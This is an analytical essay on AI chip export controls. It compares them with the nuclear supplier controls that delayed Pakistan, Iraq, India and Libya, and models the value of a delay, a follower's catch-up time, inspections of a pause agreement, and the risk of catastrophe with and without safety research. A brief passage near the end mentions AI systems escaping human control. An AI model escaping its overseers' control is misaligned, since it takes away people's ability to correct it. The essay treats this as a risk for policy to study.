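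### Pakistan, 1972–1987

Pakistan decided to build a nuclear weapon in 1972 and signed a contract with France for a reprocessing plant in 1976. France withdrew in 1978 under American pressure, but by then Pakistan had another route to a bomb. A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for the European enrichment consortium URENCO in the Netherlands, had brought home stolen centrifuge designs in the mid-1970s. Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* reports that he used these designs and his European contacts to build the enrichment plant that fuelled Pakistan's first bomb.

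The enrichment plant took about ten years to work well enough to supply a weapon, so Pakistan had the material by around the mid-1980s and probably a usable weapon a few years later. If France had finished the reprocessing plant in the early 1980s, and Pakistan had been willing to break its inspection agreement, it might have had plutonium two to four years sooner. If inspections would have deterred Pakistan from using the reprocessing plant for a weapon, France's withdrawal caused no delay. A reasonable estimate of the delay from France's withdrawal is therefore zero to four years.

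Controls on parts may have added to the delay, but Pakistan's network found ways around them. Such networks used chains of trading companies, false statements about the final user, and goods with specifications just below the controlled limits. Nvidia's H800 and H20 chips similarly stayed within the limits of American chip rules, but their sale was legal. Inexperience also slowed Pakistan. All six groups of centrifuges in its first plant failed within six months of starting.

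Iran's laser programme shows the effect of a refusal more clearly. In 1998, Iran ordered equipment from Russia to enrich uranium with lasers. The contract specified enrichment of 3.5–7% and at least five kilograms in the first year. The United States persuaded Russia to withhold the lasers, so Iran used lasers it had bought in Europe. Between October 2002 and January 2003, it reached only 0.8% enrichment, barely above the level of natural uranium. The refusal seriously damaged the laser project but may not have delayed Iran's nuclear programme at all, because its centrifuge work was further ahead.

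### Iraq, 1981–1991

Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osiraq reactor in June 1981. According to Hymans, the attack turned Saddam's vague intentions into a dedicated weapons project and rallied Iraq's scientists behind it. The project spent about a billion dollars over ten years. It first concentrated on enriching uranium with magnets, then began work on centrifuges in 1987. With the help of several German engineers, Iraq tested a modified URENCO centrifuge shortly before the Gulf War began in January 1991, but it had not produced any weapon-grade uranium.

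Supplier controls probably account for no more than a year or two of Iraq's delay. Inspectors found large, well-equipped secret facilities after the war, so Iraq had clearly bought most of what it wanted. Hymans blames Kamel's deadlines and abrupt changes of method for the failure. Unreliable black-market suppliers made things worse, and Iraq depended on them partly because of the controls. The 1991 war, sanctions and inspections ended the project, so nobody can say how long the 1992 controls would have delayed it.

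Legal sales also gave Iraq a possible shortcut. France and Russia had supplied highly enriched uranium as reactor fuel, under inspection. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq tried to turn this fuel into a single bomb, but technical problems stalled the attempt. Refusing to supply the fuel would have removed the shortcut, and would have done little harm to Iraq's civilian research if the reactors could have run on less enriched fuel.

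### India and Libya

Supplier controls came too late to delay India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974. Hymans dates the start of the explosives project to ten years earlier, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not yet exist when India tested. Canada and the United States then cut off most nuclear cooperation, but India kept the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the people who ran them. The cutoff slowed its civilian power programme more than its weapons programme. India did not test again until 1998, more because of its leaders' decisions than a shortage of material.

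Libya, by contrast, bought a complete kit for a centrifuge plant and a weapon design from Khan's network. When it gave up the programme in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Libya had wanted a weapon for decades, and other states' refusal to sell it one, or the plants to make one, may have delayed it for many of those years. But its failure to use the kit suggests that it could not have made good use of earlier sales either. Sanctions and negotiations with Britain and the United States also influenced its decision to stop.

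| Programme | Main supply control | Delay it probably caused | Other causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | France's withdrawal in 1978 | 0–4 years | Inexperience, failed centrifuges |
| Iraq, to 1991 | Weak controls on equipment | 0–2 years | Mismanagement, changes of method, war |
| India | None before its 1974 test | None for the first explosion | Political restraint before 1998 |
| Libya | Refusals by supplier states | Cannot be separated | Weak institutions, sanctions, diplomacy |

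These figures are judgements based on the dates of each programme. The ranges would be wider for anyone who thinks France's plant would have come with training that helped Pakistan elsewhere, or that Iraq could have hired many more foreign engineers if there had been no controls.

### Fissile material compared with compute

Physics almost fixes the amount of fissile material a weapon needs. Better designs need somewhat less, but a state can't expect the enrichment required to fall from 5,000 units of separative work to 500 if it waits. The compute needed for a given AI capability, however, falls over time, probably by about tenfold a year.

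Suppose a centrifuge plant and an AI developer could each finish their work in one year, and controls cut the capacity of both to a tenth. The plant now needs ten years, so the weapon arrives nine years late. The developer can wait a year for the compute requirement to fall tenfold and then train its model in a year, so the model arrives one year late.

The plant's owner can shorten the wait by building more or better centrifuges, but centrifuges improved slowly. A Soviet machine of the 1950s performed about 0.6 units a year and a URENCO machine of the 1980s about 30, a fiftyfold gain in roughly 30 years, or about 1.14-fold a year. Nuclear delays are therefore a poor guide to how long chip controls can delay a programme. If nuclear controls postponed competent programmes by only a few years when the requirement was almost fixed, equally leaky chip controls should postpone them by less, because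 the compute requirement falls quickly.

Khan's sales resemble the spread of a trained model in that the recipient gets the results of someone else's work and the original owner cannot take the knowledge back. But Khan's customers still had to make or assemble thousands of precise machines and keep them running. Someone who copies an AI model's weights gets the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it, which is 18 H100s for Kimi K3. Governments also dismantled Khan's network in 2003 and 2004 by seizing shipments and arresting some of its members, which would not have worked against files on thousands of computers.

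Chips also have far more legitimate buyers than centrifuges. The world has more than 20 million H100-equivalents, so 10,000, enough to train a model like GPT-4, are about 0.05% of the total. Nuclear suppliers had similar trouble with dual-use goods, and still do. *Drawing Lessons for Nuclear Export Controls and Safeguards* cites drones in the Ukraine war as a warning, because their makers could buy many foreign components on the open market. It describes resale as an even harder problem, and the same is true for chips.

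Controls on chipmaking tools have one advantage that may make them last longer than controls on centrifuge parts did. Kemp argues that nuclear controls were weak because centrifuge technology stood still while the industries of poorer countries caught up with it. Leading chips keep improving, and the ordinary machine tools that were enough to copy a 1960s centrifuge are not enough to copy an EUV machine.

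Hymans considers poor management the main cause of slow nuclear programmes, but it is unlikely to hold back China's AI companies as it held back Iraq. China's own bomb project is a better comparison. The Soviet Union withdrew its advisers in 1960, but China tested its first device in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of its original target. Hymans credits Nie Rongzhen, a manager who protected his scientists from political interference. Losing a foreign supplier may delay a capable organisation much less than the average across all programmes suggests.

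### What happened during the delays

Supplier controls alone probably delayed a competent and determined state by between zero and about four years. Longer delays occurred, but bad management, war or weak commitment contributed to nearly all of them.

Some of the programmes ended before they produced a weapon. By Hymans's count, six of the ten projects that began after 1970 had failed by 2012, and Iran's was still undecided. In Iraq, the decisive event was a war that Saddam started for other reasons. Libya gave up its programme after negotiations. Suppliers also used the time to improve their rules, basing the dual-use controls of 1992 on what inspectors had learned in Iraq. In these cases, a delay of a few years was worth more than its length suggests, because it left more time for something else to stop the programme.

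Pakistan also used the delay to build a procurement network that could get around export controls, and Khan later used the network to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The controls thus helped turn a buyer they had failed to stop into a supplier. Chip controls could have a similar effect if China's chip industry grew large enough to export AI chips to other restricted countries.

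AI programmes are also less likely than nuclear ones to end during a delay. A bomb project earns nothing, so a leader who cancels one after years of poor results saves money. AI companies sell access to each new model, and their customers and investors want the next one. The kind of frustration Koch describes might persuade a small company to give up training its own models, but it is much less likely to persuade a government that considers AI important to its economy.

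## What the delay is worth if nothing is done with it

A delay has some value even if nobody uses the time to prepare. Suppose that once a dangerous capability becomes available, it causes harm at a constant rate of *h* a year. People discount future harm at a rate *r*. Each year also brings a chance *q* that protection arrives by itself and ends the harm for good, for example because unrelated research produces a vaccine. Without a delay, the present value of the harm is h / (r + q). A delay of *D* years reduces it to

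h × e^(−(r+q)D) / (r + q)

The delay therefore removes a share 1 − e^(−(r+q)D) of the harm. With a discount rate of 3%, the shares are:

| Delay | No protection (*q* = 0) | *q* = 10% a year | *q* = 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5% | 6% | 15% |
| 1 year | 3% | 12% | 28% |
| 2 years | 6% | 23% | 48% |
| 5 years | 14% | 48% | 81% |

An unused two-year delay avoids roughly two years of harm. If the harm is $10 billion a year, the delay avoids about $19 billion when *q* is zero and $18 billion when *q* is 10%. The second amount is smaller but is a larger share of the total, because the total harm is $77 billion instead of $333 billion.

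The model also assumes that work on protection continues before the capability arrives, and the value of an unused delay depends heavily on this assumption. If people start looking for protection only after the first attacks, the delay postpones the protection by as much as the harm. A two-year delay then removes only 6% of the harm, whatever the value of *q*.

Some dangers are a single irreversible catastrophe rather than a steady loss. Suppose the catastrophe strikes at a rate of 20% a year once the capability is available, and protection arrives at a rate of 10% a year. The chance that the catastrophe ever happens is then about 67%, and a two-year delay lowers it to 55%. If protection never arrives, the catastrophe eventually happens, and the delay only gives people two more years.

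A delay also gives governments time in which they may learn how dangerous a capability is before they have to respond to it. An actor may lose interest during the delay, as some leaders did when they gave up nuclear programmes. In the model, such an event has the same effect as protection arriving by itself.

### What a delay costs

Chips have many uses, so a shortage that delays a cyber weapon also delays medical research and ordinary software. If the actor would have gained benefits worth *b* a year from the same capability, the delay is worth having only if *h* is larger than *b*.

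Controls also reduce the seller's trade. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) warns that strict controls would shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's biggest chip market and leave it to Chinese competitors. Those competitors could then grow faster, which would shorten the delay from any later controls.

Chip controls can also damage relations between the United States and China. China supplies rare earths that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and it could restrict them further in retaliation. Kyle Chan of Brookings says in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that the American AI boom relies on many data-centre components from China. Retaliation could therefore slow American AI development too.

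### A year's delay of a rival

The Brookings article argues that the toughest controls make sense only if superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in all cognitive tasks, is near. If American companies built it while controls were holding China back, the United States might gain a permanent advantage. Otherwise, China would catch up and American chipmakers would have lost sales for little benefit. If controls hold China back for three years and superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving in any year, the chance that it arrives during the delay is 14%. If the yearly chance is 20%, the three-year chance is 49%.

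The article appeared in February 2026 and assumed that AI progress had reached a plateau. That assumption now looks wrong. By September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. The conditional argument still holds, but only for a delay that ends. If controls kept a rival one year behind the frontier indefinitely, the leader would be a year ahead whether superintelligence arrived in 2028 or 2040. A rival's cyber capability can also do harm long before anyone builds superintelligence.

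In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) sees another use for a lead. He wants leading companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up, and says they must "make wise use of the time we gain". A country with no lead would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Amodei accepts this limit on how far democracies can slow down. Amodei therefore supports chip controls and a lead "as large as possible", in part because delaying a rival by a year could give the leader up to a year for safety work.

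Slowing down might use up less of the lead than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer for models to learn from, so the lead might barely change. If American companies instead cut the compute they used for development, ChinaTalk expects they would lose part of the lead, but probably not all.

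Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, measures the American lead in compute instead of months. He puts it at about nine to one and argues that it will turn increasingly into a speed advantage as AI systems do more of the research. A leader could then slow down for a while and speed up again if a rival came close. Chip controls are valuable for preserving that option. But the strategy would fail if the controls failed during the slowdown, or if China pooled its compute and American companies could not. Parrack considers both objections.

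If the leader neither slows down nor prepares, it has the dangerous capability for a year before its rival does, and then both have it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country needs to lead in, for how long, and how a small advantage in models would become military domination. Without answers, the table above gives the minimum value of delaying the rival by a year, which is 3% of the harm with no protection and 12% with a 10% chance of protection each year. To claim much more, a government has to say what it will do in that year or why the year is likely to be decisive.

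According to Kumari, President Trump opposes slowing down and says that "whoever wins AI wins". Believing that the lead itself will be decisive is a coherent reason to want one, but someone who believes this would not use the lead for safety work. The benefits Amodei expects from controls therefore depend on who is in charge of the leading country.

### How long a follower needs to catch up

A leader that stops can stay ahead for longer than its lead suggests. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that progresses partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. Its speed is

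a + δG

where *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks and the follower has less and less to learn. It catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

A follower that is six months behind, and was keeping pace before the leader stopped, would catch up in six months if it did all its own research at a constant speed. If learning from the leader had provided 80% of its progress, it would start at the same speed but slow to a fifth of it by the end, and would need 12 months. In Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up over time, that share is 81%.

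Gan took the 12-month catch-up time and the six-month lag as inputs from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI Futures Model, and then calculated the 81% share that would make them consistent. With the same catch-up time, the constant-speed formula gives a share of 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag. If a follower six months behind needed only eight months to catch up, the share would be about 45%. ChinaTalk's estimates support the assumed lag and suggest that following matters a lot. But no leading country has ever stopped, so nobody has measured how long a follower would take to catch up.

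The model gives another way to estimate what chip controls add. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute. If the follower lost nine-tenths of its compute when the leader stopped, its own research would slow by a factor of 3.2. The constant-speed formula then gives a catch-up time of about 19 and a half months instead of 12, a delay of about seven and a half months. The simple delay formula gives a year for the same cut if the compute requirement falls tenfold each year. Gan's model probably understates the effect of the cut because it lets the follower learn from the leader without using any compute.

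Gan considers milder restrictions. In the full model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months to the catch-up time, halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months, and halving the rate at which it learns from the leader adds 2.9 months. The last result depends on the assumption that learning from the leader provides most of the follower's progress, so it doesn't necessarily favour better security over chip controls. Gan also doesn't consider what each measure would cost or whether a government could achieve it.

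### Compute that builds up during a pause

Now suppose the two countries agree to stop improving their models. Both keep their existing capabilities, so the visible gap between them stays the same. But if they continue to add chips, either could move faster once it broke the agreement. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. The time a follower would need to catch up in secret then falls throughout the pause:

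| Months since the pause began | Time the follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months |
| 6 | 10.3 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months |

The leader has to discover the breach and restart its own research before the follower overtakes it. Inspectors who would catch a breach in time at the start of the pause could be too late two years in. For example, a standard that requires inspectors to detect a breach within a year is adequate at the start, but a follower that broke the agreement a year into the pause could overtake the leader in less than nine months.

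Gan also asks how long both countries would be willing to keep such an agreement. Each is tempted to cheat, but less so if it expects inspectors to catch it before it gets ahead. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to find breaches faster, which costs more. Each country will pay for inspections only while they cost less than it gains from avoiding a race. In Gan's example, inspections can be fast enough to deter cheating and still worth their cost until the follower's catch-up time falls to about 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause.

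This date depends on values that Gan chose for illustration. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents any agreement. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last only 10.9 months. Gan also assumes that a country loses something important as soon as a rival passes its frozen models. In the main example, the leader would still reach the most advanced stage first after its planned restart, so this assumption holds only if losing the lead temporarily matters in itself.

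Limits on chips could prevent this erosion. If both countries stopped both improving their models and adding compute, the catch-up time would stay constant. Controls on the follower alone would slow its preparations for a breach, but the leader's compute would keep growing, giving the follower more reason to fear that the leader might cheat. Gan finds that the date can fall to 12.4 months if the leader's ability to break out grows in this way.

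### Pauses with and without safety research

Gan's follower model includes a direct comparison between using a pause and wasting it. It covers what Gan calls a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate software engineering for machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Safety research lowers the risk from every later model. The comparison gives these chances of a worldwide catastrophe when the follower keeps racing:

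| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% |
| Pauses for 12 months and uses its compute to serve customers | 71% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% |

The unused pause still lowers the risk because Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning comes from sources that need no dedicated compute, such as models already in use. The pause with safety research lowers the risk more than five times as much. Part of this difference may arise because the leader also loses its lead in the unused pause.

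All three figures assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches the final stage. If the other country's development remains dangerous until it also finishes, the risks are 99%, 96% and 94%. In that case, even a well-used pause achieves little unless the other country also makes its models safer.

How much safety research can achieve in a year is the largest unknown. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, starts from the AI Futures Project's judgement that the takeoff carries a 75% risk for the leader at full speed and 40% under strict regulation. He treats the regulation as a one-year pause with normal safety research, and calculates that each month of research must then remove 8.3% of all later risk. His formula also gives the results of the same pause if research were more or less productive:

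| Productivity of safety research | Risk after a one-year pause |
|---|---|
| Nothing learned | 76% |
| Half of Gan's value | 57% |
| Gan's value | 40% |
| Twice Gan's value | 17% |

If nobody learns anything during the pause, it slightly raises the total risk, because people spend another year exposed to the existing model. The exact figures mean little, since nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. Amodei argues that researchers can do much more safety work with current models than they could with earlier ones, which is encouraging, but he doesn't estimate how much that work lowers the risk.

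Customers also lose a lot when a company spends an entire pause on safety. In one of Gan's plans, a company first spends a year using all its compute for safety research and then follows its normal development schedule. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so the schedule takes an eighth of its compute instead of half, and the rest goes to more safety research. Customers receive nothing for the first 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. This plan could still reduce the risk of catastrophe to 8% even if research were only about 70% as productive as Gan's fitted value. If research matched the fitted value, customers would lose 4.1% under a plan with 7.5 months of initial safety research.

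### Delay from the standpoint of people alive today

The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts more weight on what people lose by waiting. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. A safe superintelligence might cure most diseases and ageing. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without it and 1,400 years with it. Building it immediately would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97%, because

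(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is that chance. Bostrom then allows the risk to fall as safety research advances. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a 2.5% chance of dying in any year. If superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone, waiting another year is worthwhile on these figures only if it lowers that chance by about 1.9 percentage points. If the chance is 50%, a reduction of about 1.2 points is enough.

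The best delay is short when safety research advances either very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. It is longest at speeds in between, though most of those delays are still under ten years. Discounting the future at 3% a year lengthens the best delay, because the centuries of extra life then count for less.

Under Bostrom's argument, an unused delay is a loss only if it postpones the first superintelligence. Chip controls on a rival leave the leading country free to build one, and people in both countries could benefit from the resulting medical advances. His argument is therefore much stronger against an international halt than against export controls, unless the controls also slow the leading country.

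The result also depends on counting only people already alive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, although Bostrom has argued elsewhere that their interests could justify very long delays. A critic on LessWrong expects people to quote the paper in favour of acceleration even though it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Someone, apparently Bostrom, replied that the paper's standpoint is only one part of a plausible ethical view and not the one he would endorse overall. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, rejects the paper's conclusion as accelerationism.

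In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom favours a brief pause between developing the most advanced AI and fully deploying it, so that researchers can study the actual system. In Gan's model, the best time for the leader to pause is instead at the start of an 18-month takeoff, though it moves to nearly 15 months into a 36-month one. Bostrom and Gan disagree partly because Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive at every stage. If better models make it much more productive, later months are worth more, and controls that delay the final stages would be more useful than controls that delay the early ones.

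### The adaptation buffer

Safety research is the main use of the time if the danger comes from AI systems themselves. If the danger is that people might misuse them, society can also prepare its defences. Toner, who works on AI policy, calls the time available for this an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It runs from a clear forecast of a dangerous capability to the day bad actors can use it.

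Toner thinks the abilities of the leading models can be used to predict much of what cheaper models will soon be able to do. She rejects the goal of indefinitely preventing those abilities from spreading. As the necessary compute falls, governments would have to watch more and more people, and the controls would still become less effective. But she supports a limited delay to give defenders more time to work.

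Toner's examples for cybersecurity include training the operators of power grids and other essential services, building new defensive tools with the best available models, and planning how to recover from major attacks. She suggests defending against biological attacks by screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks sooner, and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She describes these as a sketch and says that experts in the two fields should make the actual recommendations.

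A delay can be too short to finish defensive work, in which case a few more months may be very valuable. Suppose hospitals need 18 months to secure their computers but have only six before attackers get the capability. They would be exposed to attack for a year. Another year of delay would remove that exposure, and any delay beyond that would add nothing. If the hospitals never started the work, the extra year would only postpone the first attacks.

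Better forecasts can lengthen the buffer as much as chip controls can. If open models match the leaders on cyber tasks after four to seven months, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimated, defenders who wait for a leading model to show the capability have only that long to prepare. If they could reliably predict it a year earlier, they would have 16 to 19 months, even if access to chips stayed the same. Tests of how much AI helps novices, such as the laboratory trial of 2025, are useful for this reason even when their results are unclear.

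Preparation can also reduce the value of a delay. Suppose protection normally has a 10% chance of arriving each year, and a special effort raises this to 30% for two years. In the value model, a two-year delay with this effort avoids 48% of the harm, while the effort alone avoids 29% and the delay alone avoids 23%. The delay adds 19 percentage points when people prepare and 23 when they do not, because preparation prevents some of the harm that the delay would otherwise have prevented. Defenders still have good reason to prepare if controls fail, since the effort avoids 29% of the harm without any delay.

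Toner doubts that her approach would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years, or if somebody found a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She is also less optimistic about using it against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

### How much preparation has happened

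The main American chip controls began four years ago. The evidence of preparation since then is patchy, and most of it concerns AI companies rather than the hospitals, utilities and health agencies that would have to withstand an attack.

Companies have done the most to forecast dangerous capabilities. Toner credits the leading developers with starting to test how much their models help people make biological weapons. She concluded that the adaptation buffer for novices making known pathogens had already begun, partly because OpenAI had said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. The later laboratory trial found no clear effect on whether novices could complete the core tasks, so the buffer may have been longer than she feared.

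Companies have also taken steps to slow development or make their models safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation and lists voluntary measures at Anthropic. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that one of these is a 14-day version of a "speed limit" on AI systems that help build their successors. Two weeks is short compared with the delays chip controls might cause, but the experience could make a longer pause easier for the company.

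Public measures have moved more slowly, and sometimes backwards. Toner gave the DNA screening rules in President Biden's executive order as an example of useful preparation, but President Trump has since revoked that order. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* starts from the contrast between fast AI progress and slow political institutions. Governments also have not agreed on what to use the delay for. Toner told Robert Wiblin in an interview that there had been very little agreement on the goal of the export controls, because many people in Washington could support any policy that would hurt China.

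None of this is direct evidence of how well society could withstand an attack. Better measures would include the share of DNA orders that suppliers screen, how long hospitals and power companies take to fix known software flaws, and how many days stocks of protective equipment would last. If these improved quickly, a high value of *q* would be reasonable, and a two-year delay could remove a quarter or more of the expected harm. Until there is evidence of such improvement, the first table's no-protection column is the safer guide for a government deciding how much to pay for a delay.
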